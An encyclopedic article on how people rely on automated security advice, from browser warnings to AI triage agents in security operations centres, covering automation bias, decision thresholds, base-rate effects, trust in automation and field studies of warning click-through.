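# Human reliance on automated security advice and the oversight of AI defenders

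## Automated security advice and the people who act on it

Automated security advice is a warning, verdict, recommended action or chat answer about computer security that software produces for a person to act on. Browsers warn about websites that look fraudulent, and mail programs put banners above suspicious messages. The advice is often right and sometimes wrong, and the person who receives it may not have time to check it properly. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and computer security have studied when people follow the advice, when they ignore it, and whether they notice when it is wrong. The subject matters more now that companies sell AI defenders, which are AI systems that detect, investigate or respond to attacks on a network, with or without human approval. Anyone who supervises an AI defender has to decide repeatedly whether to accept its output.

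### A queue of reported emails

Many companies give employees a button for reporting an email that looks like phishing, a fraudulent message meant to steal a password or plant malicious software. Each report creates an alert, and the security team has to work out whether the email is dangerous. According to Microsoft's own figures, reported in Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025), 90 percent of the emails that employees report are harmless, and an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to establish that for one of them. At that upper limit, a hundred reports would take 45 hours of work on harmless mail alone.

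Microsoft introduced an AI agent for this queue in March 2025. The agent starts when an employee's report creates an alert. Microsoft says it analyses the email's text, runs attachments and links in a safe environment, examines screenshots and compares the results with the company's data on known threats. The agent closes the alert if it classifies the email as harmless, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the email as malicious. In both cases it attaches a plain-language explanation and a diagram of the steps that led to the verdict. Microsoft has since extended the agent to some alerts about cloud systems and user accounts, and reports gains in accuracy and efficiency from controlled evaluations.

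An analyst starts her shift with a queue that software has already sorted. She can filter it for the agent's cases, read the agent's reasons and change a classification. Her correction goes into an audit record, and it affects the agent's later verdicts only if she chooses to teach the agent with it. She can also review the cases the agent closed, but the product saves time because analysts don't review most of them.

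Some invented numbers show what follows from that. Suppose employees report 100 emails, of which 10 are phishing, and the agent sorts them like this:

| | Email is phishing | Email is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves the alert open as malicious | 9 (true positives) | 2 (false positives) |
| Agent closes the alert as harmless | 1 (false negative) | 88 (true negatives) |

These are the four possible outcomes of any yes/no detector. An analyst who works carefully through the 11 open alerts will probably find both false positives, but she will miss the false negative because it is among the 89 closed alerts, which she has no particular reason to open.

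Microsoft's labels can be confusing. When an employee reports a harmless email, the agent marks it "False Positive" because the report was a false alarm. If the agent puts that label on a real phishing email, the agent's error is a false negative. "Benign verdict" is a clearer name for a tool's statement that an item is harmless.

### Where alerts come from

The analyst in this example works in a security operations centre, or SOC, the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American not-for-profit research organisation MITRE, reports that there are thousands of SOCs worldwide and that no two are organised in exactly the same way. A large company may run several, while a small business may have none and either give the work to someone who also has another job or pay an outside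 provider to do it.

Most of them use similar basic machinery. Computers, mail servers and network devices write logs of their activity. David S writes in *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a 2023 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the central tool takes in the logs, looks for connections between events, checks them against rules and puts out alerts. An alert is a notice that an event, such as a login from an unusual place, has matched a rule or a model and may need a person's attention. Triage is the first sorting of alerts into those that need work and those that the team can close.

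Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe how security operations centres (SOCs) usually divide the work. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate what Tier 1 passes on, and Tier 3 analysts search for attackers whom no alert has revealed. Large organisations may record tens to hundreds of billions of events a day and run hundreds or thousands of detection rules over them. Analysts cope with the steady stream of mostly harmless alerts by suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming by severity, or relying on the tool's severity score. So SOC analysts already relied a good deal on automated advice before anyone added a language model.

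The false positive rate can also understate how often an analyst's open alerts are false. Ndichu and colleagues define it as the share of harmless alerts that are labeled malicious, which in the invented queue is 2 out of 90, or about 2 percent. But 2 of the analyst's 11 open alerts are false, or about 18 percent. The gap between the two figures grows as real attacks become rarer.

### Forms of advice

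A triage verdict is only one form of automated security advice. The forms differ in who receives the advice and how much it leaves them to decide.

| Form of advice | Usual recipient | Decision that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Browser warning | Home user, employee | Leave the site or click through |
| Phishing label on an email | Home user, employee | Open, delete or report the message |
| Triage verdict with reasons | Analyst | Accept or change the classification |
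| Recommended containment, such as cutting a laptop off from the network | Analyst, or a manager who answers for the disruption | Approve or reject |
| Chat answer | Anyone, from a home user with an odd text message to an analyst with an unfamiliar command | Believe it, check it or ignore it |
| Action taken without asking | Analyst or manager, after the fact | Let it stand or undo it |

A home user who sees a browser warning can check little beyond the site's address, while an analyst with enough time can pull logs and run an attachment in isolation. Evidence about one group should therefore be applied to the other only with caution. A browser warning also interrupts the user by blocking the page until they respond, whereas a benign verdict that closes an alert requires no response.

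### Following advice too much and too little

Over-reliance means following automated advice that is wrong when the person could have discovered the error. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, defines over-reliance broadly as any acceptance of incorrect advice. A narrower definition, limited to errors the person could have detected, suits security better. A skilled attacker may leave nothing in an email that an analyst could detect with the tools at hand. If the analyst then accepts a wrong verdict on that email, calling it over-reliance would suggest that more care could have prevented the mistake.

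High accuracy is not the same as appropriate reliance, as Raees and Papangelis also point out. An analyst who accepted every verdict in the invented queue would be right 97 times out of 100, but she would add no protection against the agent's errors because she would have accepted anything it produced.

One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to give automated output more weight than the available evidence warrants. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes people discounting information that contradicts automated output. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka defines two kinds of error that automation bias can lead to. A commission error occurs when someone follows an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite contrary information. An omission error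 occurs when someone misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it.

Skitka used a flight simulation with 80 undergraduates to measure how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce, and how often they follow its wrong advice. The students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events over eight trials. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, and nearly a quarter of the students followed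 all six.

The students with the aid did better overall than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, so the aid helped on balance but did harm when it failed. The students who used it put its reliability at about 81 percent, when the true figure was 94 percent, and still followed its wrong directives, so mild distrust evidently did not protect them. It is hard to say how far these results carry over to a SOC. Analysts know far more about their work than the students knew about flying, but the students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, while an analyst may need half an hour to check a piece of advice.

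An analyst can make either error with the same phishing email in the triage queue. She commits an error of commission if she opens the closed alert, reads the agent's reasons and agrees that the email is harmless despite a visibly forged sender address. She commits an error of omission if she never opens the alert. Better explanations might help prevent the first error, but they can't prevent the second because she never reads them.

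### Alarms, silence and company rules

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), the engineering researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is refraining from precautions while it is silent. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, had suggested the distinction. Students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment.

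Both of Meyer's terms have other meanings in this field, so it is safer to say "responding to alarms" and "relying on silence". Responding to an alarm makes sense if alarms are usually right, while relying on silence makes sense if the tool rarely misses anything. In the invented queue, the agent leaves 11 alerts open, 9 of them correctly, and closes 89, 88 of them correctly. The one it closes wrongly is the only successful attack, so relying on its silence is less safe than the higher accuracy suggests.

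Policy compliance is separate from following security advice. It means obeying an organisation's security rules, such as completing the yearly training, locking the screen and reporting suspicious mail. An employee can do all of that and still click through a browser warning when busy. Rules can even push people towards over-reliance. If a manager requires analysts to approve containment requests within five minutes, an analyst who obeys may have no time to check whether a request is mistaken.

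### Three positions for a human supervisor

A person can supervise an AI defender by approving an action before it happens, by watching the system work and stepping in if necessary, or by reviewing what it did afterwards. Microsoft's security products offer versions of all three.

Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes how security software can remove malicious files either automatically or after a person approves. Under "semi-automation", a person must approve some or all removals, and a request left unanswered for seven days expires and counts as rejected. Under "full automation", the software removes files immediately, and staff can undo the removal later. If nobody reviews a suspect file, it therefore stays in place when removal needs approval, but stays removed under full automation even if it was harmless.

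Microsoft recommends full automation, and reports that customers who used it had 40 percent more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers using less automation. This is some evidence that approval queues let real threats linger. But the customers chose their own settings, and the figure doesn't count harmless files that the software removed by mistake.

Supervision during action is the least clearly defined of the three in these products. Analysts can filter the queue for incidents the triage agent is working on, and could in principle intervene. Review afterwards is more clearly defined. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes a log where staff can see automatic actions, release a device from containment or re-enable a user account.

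A single setting can mix these positions, so a company could easily believe that a person approves every action when that is true only of some. Microsoft's "attack disruption" feature contains a device and the user accounts on it as soon as it detects an attack in progress. According to Microsoft, it does so without manual approval even for devices on the semi-automatic level. To exempt a group of devices, an administrator has to switch off automated response for them, which Microsoft advises only for a small number of devices.

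Researchers disagree about how much security work people should keep doing. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a review of 48 articles, quotes some who hold that uncertainty in security makes human oversight necessary and others who want responses as close to fully automated as possible. The argument for full automation is largely about speed, while the argument for oversight assumes that human reviewers would catch the machine's errors, which studies can test.

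### Behaviour, intention and opinion

Studies of this subject measure behaviour (what people do with a piece of advice), intention (what they say they would do) and opinion (what they think of the tool, usually as a rating of trust). These can differ, since someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI system did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.425. Stated reliance accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. A survey in which analysts say they always check the tool's verdicts is therefore weak evidence that they do.

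Experiments measure behaviour most directly. In a common design the participant gives an answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two standard measures. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their initial answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards it:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

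If an analyst puts the chance that an email is phishing at 20 percent, the tool puts it at 80 percent, and she settles on 50 percent, the weight on the tool's advice is 0.5. Neither measure shows whether it was wise to move toward the advice. To judge that, researchers must know which advice was correct and count responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

Logs from working SOCs also record behaviour, and under real conditions, but often nobody knows which verdicts were wrong. Agreement in a log doesn't prove reliance either, because the analyst may have reached the same verdict unaided. Telling reliance from unaided agreement requires independent review, in which a person judges the case before, or without, seeing the tool's verdict. Interviews can reveal reasons and workarounds that logs don't contain, but they depend on what people notice about themselves and are willing to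 tell. The experiments are limited too, because most of them tested novices (20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed).

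## What theory predicts about when people follow security advice

Whether someone should follow a piece of security advice depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Decision theory combines these into a threshold for when people ought to follow advice. Researchers have also used ideas from economics and psychology to explain what people actually do, and some of their explanations make ignoring advice look fairly sensible.

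### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that an alert points to a real attack. Acting on a false alarm has a cost C, which might be half an hour of an analyst's time or a morning without a laptop. Acting on a real alert avoids a loss L, counted after subtracting the cost of the action. Compared with ignoring the alert, acting gains L with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It is the better choice on average when

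pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so a person should act when

p > C / (C + L)

If C and L are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If L is ten times C, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9.1 percent, and it makes sense to act on alerts that are probably false.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses the same formula to decide which alerts a tool should recommend investigating. It assumes that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.1 percent. A simulation compared this with a 70 percent threshold, which represented analysts who investigate only when the tool's confidence seems high. The 70 percent threshold missed more attacks. That result was nearly guaranteed, because a lower threshold sends more alerts to investigation, and the simulation had no human participants.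 Still, an analyst who sees "40 percent likely malicious" could easily find it reassuring, even though it is more than four times the level at which she should investigate under the paper's assumption.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Take 10,000 events, of which 10 are attacks, and a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless events. On average it sorts them like this:

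| | Attack | Harmless event |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9.9 | 99.9 |
| No alert | 0.1 | 9,890.1 |

About 10 of the roughly 110 alerts are real, so p, the probability that an alert is real, is 9.9 / 109.8, or about 9 percent. Expecting a "99 percent accurate" detector to be right in 99 percent of its alerts is the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how common attacks are.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) worked through a harsher case, a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Only 20 of the million records come from attacks. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent would be real. Axelsson doubted that detectors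 could reach such low false alarm rates while still catching most attacks.

Detecting more attacks hardly raises p here. In the example with 10,000 events, a detector that caught every attack would raise p only from 9.0 to 9.1 percent, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to about 50 percent.

When alerts are right 9 percent of the time and L is ten times C, ignoring them is only very slightly better than checking them. But if an alert takes half an hour to check, checking is worthwhile whenever an attack would do the organisation harm equivalent to more than about five and a half hours of work, and many intrusions would do far more. So the base rate alone is a rather weak reason for a SOC analyst to ignore alerts.

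Lack of time is a better reason to ignore alerts. Checking all 110 would take 55 hours. In an eight-hour shift the analyst can check 16, and if she can't tell which look promising, she can expect to find one or two of the ten attacks. Each check also takes time she could have spent on another alert, so the true value of C is higher than half an hour's pay. She has to ignore most of the alerts, so she needs to decide which ones.

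Axelsson made a stronger claim, that a security officer would learn to ignore all alarms if only a low proportion were real, even if she had time to investigate every one. He remarked that burglars should tackle an ordinary alarm system in the daytime, when the guards are used to false alarms. His claim is a prediction about learning and doesn't follow from the arithmetic. He offered it as his belief and left open what proportion of false alarms an officer would tolerate.

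*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that wait before responding to a signal, a middle course between acting on every alert and ignoring them all. Waiting for a second alert could help. In the example, the detector is 99 times as likely to respond to an attack as to a harmless event, so an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 99. One alert raises the odds from about 1 to 1,000 to about 1 to 10. A second, independent alert about the same user would raise them to nearly 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91 percent. This calculation depends heavily on the alerts being independent, and they may not be. A backup program that triggers a false alarm tonight will probably trigger the same one tomorrow, so the second alert would add almost no information, and waiting for it would give a real attacker an extra day.

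### Why silence is easy to trust

Rare attacks have the opposite effect on a detector's silence, making it nearly always right, whatever the detection rate. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. In the example, the detector stays silent on about 9,890 events and misses 0.1 attacks on average, so a silent event has about a 1 in 99,000 chance of being an attack.

Even if the detector missed all ten attacks, its silence would be right 99.9 percent of the time. An analyst who checked 100 silent events at random would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one of the attacks. A useless detector would therefore look to her much like an excellent one, and she could keep trusting it for a long time without being careless in any ordinary sense.

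The threshold also applies to silence and benign verdicts, with p as the chance that the tool has missed something. In the invented queue of reported emails, 1 of the 89 closed alerts was a phishing email. At half an hour each, checking all 89 would take 44.5 hours and find that one email. This is worth doing if the attack would have caused more than 44.5 hours of work. That is plausible for a malicious attachment that spreads through a network, but less so for the theft of a password to a rarely used account. Whether analysts are right to leave closed alerts unread depends partly on the tool's miss rate, which they usually don't know.

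### Herley's argument for ignoring advice

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, applied cost-benefit reasoning to ordinary users. Security professionals often regard people who ignore their advice as lazy or ignorant. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that these people are making a sound economic choice, because most advice takes more effort than it saves. In his notation, advice is worth following only if

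ΔCost < Δp · H

Here H is the harm to a victim, Δp is how much the advice reduces the yearly chance of becoming a victim, and ΔCost is the effort of following it for a year. This agrees with the decision threshold. If an action always works and costs C whether or not the attack is real, then L is H − C and the threshold becomes C/H, so a person should act when C < pH.

Phishing was one of Herley's main examples. He used an estimate that it catches 0.37 percent of users a year and assumed that each victim spends ten hours clearing up, an average of 2.22 minutes per user per year. Spending a minute a day inspecting web addresses for signs of fraud takes 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long as the habit would save even if it worked perfectly. He put yearly phishing losses in the United States at $60 million, or 33 cents for each adult online. Users themselves lost even less, because banks usually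 refunded victims.

His other example was the certificate warning, which a browser shows when a website can't properly prove its identity. Herley found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user from harm. Almost all the warnings came from legitimate sites with expired or badly configured certificates. If p is practically zero, heeding the warning isn't worth even a few seconds of effort.

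Herley's own observations raise a difficulty with this example. He notes that fraudulent sites mostly do without certificates because attackers would rather not risk the warning. The warnings may therefore have been deterring one type of attack, and counting the users saved when a warning appeared would miss that benefit. If everyone clicked through, attackers would have less reason to avoid false certificates, and p would rise.

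The argument is also much stronger against constant vigilance than against a well-targeted warning. A daily habit takes effort even on days when nothing is wrong, but a warning that appears only on suspicious pages and is right 9 percent of the time would justify up to 54 minutes of effort each time it appears, if it prevented the same ten hours of harm when it was right. Herley similarly suggests aiming user education at the people most at risk.

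### The compliance budget

Herley's condition applies to each piece of advice separately, but people receive a lot of advice. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The actual and anticipated drawbacks and benefits to the individual employee were key factors in the decision. The researchers proposed that employees have a limited budget of effort for security, and expected compliance to fall off past a certain point.

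A budget changes the calculation because effort spent on one demand is no longer available for the next. An employee who has already changed two passwords and sat through a training video may ignore a warning that she would have heeded at the start of the day. The warning is just as accurate and takes the same few seconds, but little of her budget is left. Herley similarly argues that users who have exhausted their effort can accept new advice only by abandoning other advice.

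The interviews were about policy compliance, not responses to alerts, and 17 people is a small basis for a general theory. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, gives the central idea some support. It identifies a perceived conflict between security and productive work as a reason for breaking the rules. But neither set of interviews measured a budget, and people may simply dislike certain tasks, regardless of how many others they have done that day.

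### Objections to the rational user

People can weigh a risk only if they can see it. Herley thought that users understood the risks better than experts did, because most people ignore security advice and come to no obvious harm. But someone whose password is stolen may never find out, or may never connect the loss with a warning she dismissed months earlier. Herley also conceded that the security community had no data on how often most attacks succeed. This lack of data undermines users' confidence in ignoring the advice as much as it undermines experts' confidence in giving it.

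People may respond to the wording of a risk as well as its size. In *Exploring the Effects of Cybersecurity Awareness and Decision-Making Under Risk*, Hörnemann, Braun and colleagues asked 208 people to imagine possible attacks, such as a message that seemed to come from their bank. Some read that entering their password carried a 35 percent risk of theft, and others read the same odds worded as a 65 percent chance of no theft. The researchers report that 55.3 percent of participants would accept the risk under the first wording and 61 percent under the second. With roughly a hundred people reading each version, the difference could be due to chance, and the answers were about intentions in an imaginary situation. The survey also told participants the odds, which a real phishing email never does.

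The other objection is that losses often fall on someone else. Suppose that dismissing a warning saves an employee ten minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of an infection that would take the IT department 500 hours to clear up. The expected loss to the company is five hours, so the company would want her to heed the warning. If none of those hours are hers, then by the same calculation she is better off dismissing it. Herley accepts this, and uses bank refunds to explain why users don't care much about phishing. His reasoning can therefore correctly explain why people ignore advice without showing that they should.

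In a SOC, the mismatch can also be reversed. An analyst who cuts a sales team's laptops off from the network doesn't lose the sales, but she may take the blame if she leaves an attacker connected. For her, C is too low and L is too high, so she has a personal reason to approve too many containment requests.

### Protection motivation theory

Psychologists have long studied a related problem in health: why frightening people about smoking or heart disease persuades some of them to change and not others. Early studies of fear gave conflicting results. R. W. Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975, partly to make sense of them, and revised it in 1983. As Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory* explains, the theory divides a person's reasoning into threat appraisal, which is about the danger, and coping appraisal, which is about the recommended response. Most researchers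 now use a version with five beliefs. For someone who reads a phishing warning, they look like this:

| Belief | Appraisal | The reader's question | Effect on following the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Threat | How bad would a stolen password be? | Raises it |
| Vulnerability | Threat | Could this happen to me? | Raises it |
| Response efficacy | Coping | Would deleting the email protect me? | Raises it |
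| Self-efficacy | Coping | Am I able to do what the warning asks? | Raises it |
| Response cost | Coping | What if the email was important? | Lowers it |

The revised theory added self-efficacy. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, gave 153 student smokers invented essays that differed in how they described the dangers of smoking, the benefits of stopping and the reader's ability to stop. Essays that presented the danger as more probable, or stopping as more effective, led more readers to say they intended to stop. The results also supported including self-efficacy in the theory.

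In the 1975 version, the motivation to act is the product of perceived severity, vulnerability and response efficacy, so it is zero if any of them is zero. This is very close to Herley's condition, in which the benefit of advice is the harm times the reduction in its probability, except that Rogers was describing beliefs and Herley was estimating real quantities. The 1983 revision let researchers test each belief separately, and they commonly add up the effects. If the beliefs multiply, an alarming message should have no effect on someone who thinks that nothing she does will help, but it may have some if they add.

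Surveys of security behaviour have found that different components of the theory matter for different tasks, so it is more useful as a list of things to measure than as a precise forecast. A later extension adds "ownership appraisal", a person's judgement of whether protection is their own responsibility. It came from research on flooding, and Newcastle University notes that researchers have yet to validate it in other contexts. It could be relevant to AI defenders, because an employee who thinks that software handles phishing may not feel responsible for dealing with a suspicious email.

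Protection motivation theory has no separate variable for whether a warning is true. A convincing false alarm raises the reader's sense of vulnerability as much as a genuine one, and a verdict that something is safe lowers it. A theory of trust is needed to explain why the reader believes the tool.

### Lee and See's account of trust

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This attitude doesn't by itself determine what people do. For example, an analyst may trust a tool and still not use it because setting it up takes too long.

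People base their trust in a tool on what they know of its performance (its record), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). On the first day they may know only its purpose, perhaps from a sales presentation, and trust it on that basis. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the tool can do. It should also be specific to each kind of task. An AI defender might be excellent at recognising mass-market phishing but poor at spotting a forged invoice from a real supplier's account, and an analyst with one overall level of trust would rely on it too much for invoices.

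Trust and reliance affect each other. Lee and See point out that people who distrust a tool tend not to use it, so they may never learn that it has improved. People who trust it a great deal may monitor it less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. The triage agent that closes harmless emails seems likely to encourage this growing trust, because people discover its false negatives only if someone opens a closed alert or the attack visibly succeeds.

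Trust also has inertia. Lee and See describe research in which a first-order differential equation accounted for changes in trust over time. A simple equation of that type is

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

where T is current trust, T* is the level that the tool's present performance would support, and τ is the time that trust takes to adjust. After a tool gets worse, T stays above T* for a while, and the person over-relies on it. After a tool gets better, the lag produces under-reliance. A time-series model of this sort explained between 60 and 86 percent of the variance in operators' reliance in one set of experiments on industrial control. Real trust is less tidy than the equation. It depends heavily on a tool's worst behaviour, and a small unpredictable fault can damage it more than a large constant one.

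Operators in these experiments also tended to take manual control when they were confident in themselves and distrusted the automation, and to leave it running when they trusted it and doubted themselves. By this reasoning, a junior analyst would be more likely than a senior one to accept a wrong verdict, even if both trusted the tool equally.

Lee and See accept that light monitoring can be reasonable. Watching a reliable machine takes time, and checking it only occasionally may be the best balance between that time and the chance of a fault. An analyst who defers to a tool that is usually better than she is may therefore be acting rationally. This possibility also makes a Microsoft trial with security analysts harder to interpret. An experimenter who sees only that an analyst accepted a wrong verdict can't tell whether she was complacent or had reasonably relied on a tool that is usually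 right.

Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic problem in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that calibrating trust makes sense only when the options and possible outcomes are known and somebody can establish which answer was correct. They would apply the same limit to expected-utility rules, which include the decision threshold. Sorting a reported email as phishing or harmless meets these conditions fairly well, but deciding whether to shut down a hospital's network during an unfamiliar kind of attack does not, because the staff may not know what the attacker can do or which systems depend on which. A tool could correctly identify a compromised server, and disconnecting it as the tool advises could still be a poor way to protect patients.

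### Where the theories disagree

All of these theories predict that people will ignore a warning they believe to be false and burdensome to follow, so evidence that they do does not favor one theory over another. Their predictions differ when an experimenter changes one factor and holds the rest constant.

One such experiment would tell participants the true probability p that an alert is real, and pay them according to known values of C and L. Half would first watch the tool make several obvious mistakes. Under the decision threshold, this history shouldn't matter, because participants already know p. If trust works as Lee and See describe, people who saw the mistakes will follow the alert less often. Participants must believe the stated p, because otherwise the mistakes would be good evidence that the next alert is wrong.

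A sudden improvement in the tool would distinguish the same two theories. Participants who apply the threshold should change their behaviour as soon as they learn of the improvement, while those with inertia would change later. According to the research that Lee and See review, poor early performance can depress trust and reliance even after reliability has improved.

Researchers could test for a compliance budget by giving some people a series of unrelated security chores before a warning appears. Herley's condition, applied to that warning alone, predicts the same response from everyone, while Beautement and colleagues would expect the group tired by the chores to heed it less. The chores should not include similar warnings, because people respond less to things they see repeatedly (habituation), and this could produce the same result.

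Another test is to make a stranger bear the loss when a participant ignores a warning. A self-interested participant should then ignore warnings more often. Telling her that protecting the stranger is her job wouldn't change her payoff, so a purely financial account predicts no effect, while ownership appraisal predicts that she would become more careful.

For benign verdicts, the most informative experiment may be to show an analyst a single miss. Suppose she knows that a tool has closed 10,000 alerts and then learns that an audit of them all found one real attack. By the threshold rule, she should check further closed alerts only if a missed attack would cost more than 10,000 times as much as a check. But if one vivid miss lowers her trust more than thousands of correct verdicts raise it, she will start opening closed alerts at once, and the equation for trust suggests that she will gradually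 stop.

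## Security warnings shown to ordinary users: field data and experiments

Browsers can record whether users obey a warning or continue past it, so there is better data on how ordinary people respond to warnings than on how they respond to most other kinds of automated security advice. Researchers usually report the click-through rate, which is the share of warnings that users continue past. This rate alone doesn't show how often people under-rely on warnings, because it counts clicks through correct warnings together with clicks through false alarms, which may be the right decision.

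### Counting clicks in browsers

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested the long-held popular belief that users ignore nearly all security warnings, using more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown to real users. The data covered May and June of that year, according to Threatpost. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They dismissed certificate warnings much more often, 33 percent of the time in Firefox and 70 percent in Chrome, as Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings* reported.

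Most people obeyed malware and phishing warnings, but most Chrome users dismissed certificate warnings. If almost all certificate warnings were false alarms, as Herley had argued, many of the users who clicked through were probably right to, though the browser records don't show how many. The 70 percent therefore shouldn't be read as a failure rate.

The gap between the two browsers is also hard to interpret. Firefox could store a permanent exception for a site and stop warning the user about it, whereas Chrome repeated the warning in later sessions. Chrome's rate would therefore include more warnings that the user had already decided to ignore.

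Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. According to SecurityWeek, the designers removed technical terms from the main text, shortened it, made the "Back to safety" button stand out, and moved the link for proceeding into an "Advanced" section. Slides by Felt give the results of a field test of three versions. Users heeded the old warning 30.9 percent of the time (in a sample of 4,551), a version with new text but no visual steering toward safety 32.1 percent (4,075), and the full redesign 58.3 percent (4,644). The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance, so nearly all of the improvement seems to have come from the layout.

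The redesign raised the share of users who heeded the warning in the field from 37 to 62 percent, but it did not greatly improve their understanding of it. The higher share is a good result when the warning is right, but the same layout also steers people away from harmless pages when the warning is wrong, and the researchers worried that some users might never notice the "Advanced" button.

A European Commission experiment also found different effects on behaviour and knowledge. In *Nudging Online Security Behaviour with Warning Messages*, van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego (2016) had 5,065 people in five countries buy something in a mock online shop, most of them after reading one of several security messages. Messages that told people what steps to take led to safer behaviour than no message, as protection motivation theory predicts for beliefs about coping. However, the messages generally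 didn't improve participants' self-reported knowledge of how to prevent attacks. The messages were general reminders at the start of a shopping trip, not alerts about a particular danger, so the results are only indirect evidence about warnings.

### Why the same person heeds one warning and ignores another

Browser records don't show why users obey a warning or continue past it. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just encountered a real warning. They gave many reasons for their choices, which varied with the context. The study did not find one dominant flaw in modern warnings that explained the bad decisions.

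The decision threshold suggests why context matters so much. Suppose a woman sees a certificate warning on her sports club's website, which she visits every week and which never asks for a password. She can reasonably guess that somebody forgot to renew the certificate, and she has little to lose if she is wrong. The same warning on her bank's website, over airport Wi-Fi, should worry her far more. She is being consistent if she dismisses the first warning and obeys the second, although her responses would be counted in a table of click-through rates as a failure and a success.

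People may also distrust the source of a warning. In *How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings*, Pham, Lenzini and Pöhn asked 18 participants to think aloud while they dealt with phishing scenarios and several warning designs. The timing of a warning could lead participants to worry that the app displaying it was invading their privacy, instead of thinking about the consequences of a click. Click-through rates would not have revealed this reaction, though a study of 18 people can't show how common it is.

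### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated. It can develop even if every warning is correct, unlike the loss of trust that follows false alarms. Much of the evidence on habituation to security warnings comes from a group that includes information systems researchers Anthony Vance and Bonnie Anderson and neuroscientist Brock Kirwan.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, repeatedly showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further with later exposures. They also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time it is shown. In two experiments, one using the scanner and one tracking mouse movements, people habituated to it considerably less than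 to a warning that stayed the same.

The group's *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) examined whether the drop in brain activity seen within one session also occurs over a working week, and whether people stop obeying warnings. In the first experiment, participants saw warnings on five consecutive working days while the researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Attention declined over the week but partly recovered between days. The decline was again smaller when the warnings' appearance changed.

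In the second experiment, conducted outside the laboratory, participants installed apps on their own mobile devices for three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. By the end, people who always saw the standard warning heeded it substantially less. Those who saw varied versions also became less careful, but much more slowly. This is the strongest part of the evidence because it measures what people did on real devices over several weeks. However, the warnings were about permission requests, not attacks, and people may have learned something about the apps as well as growing used to the warnings.

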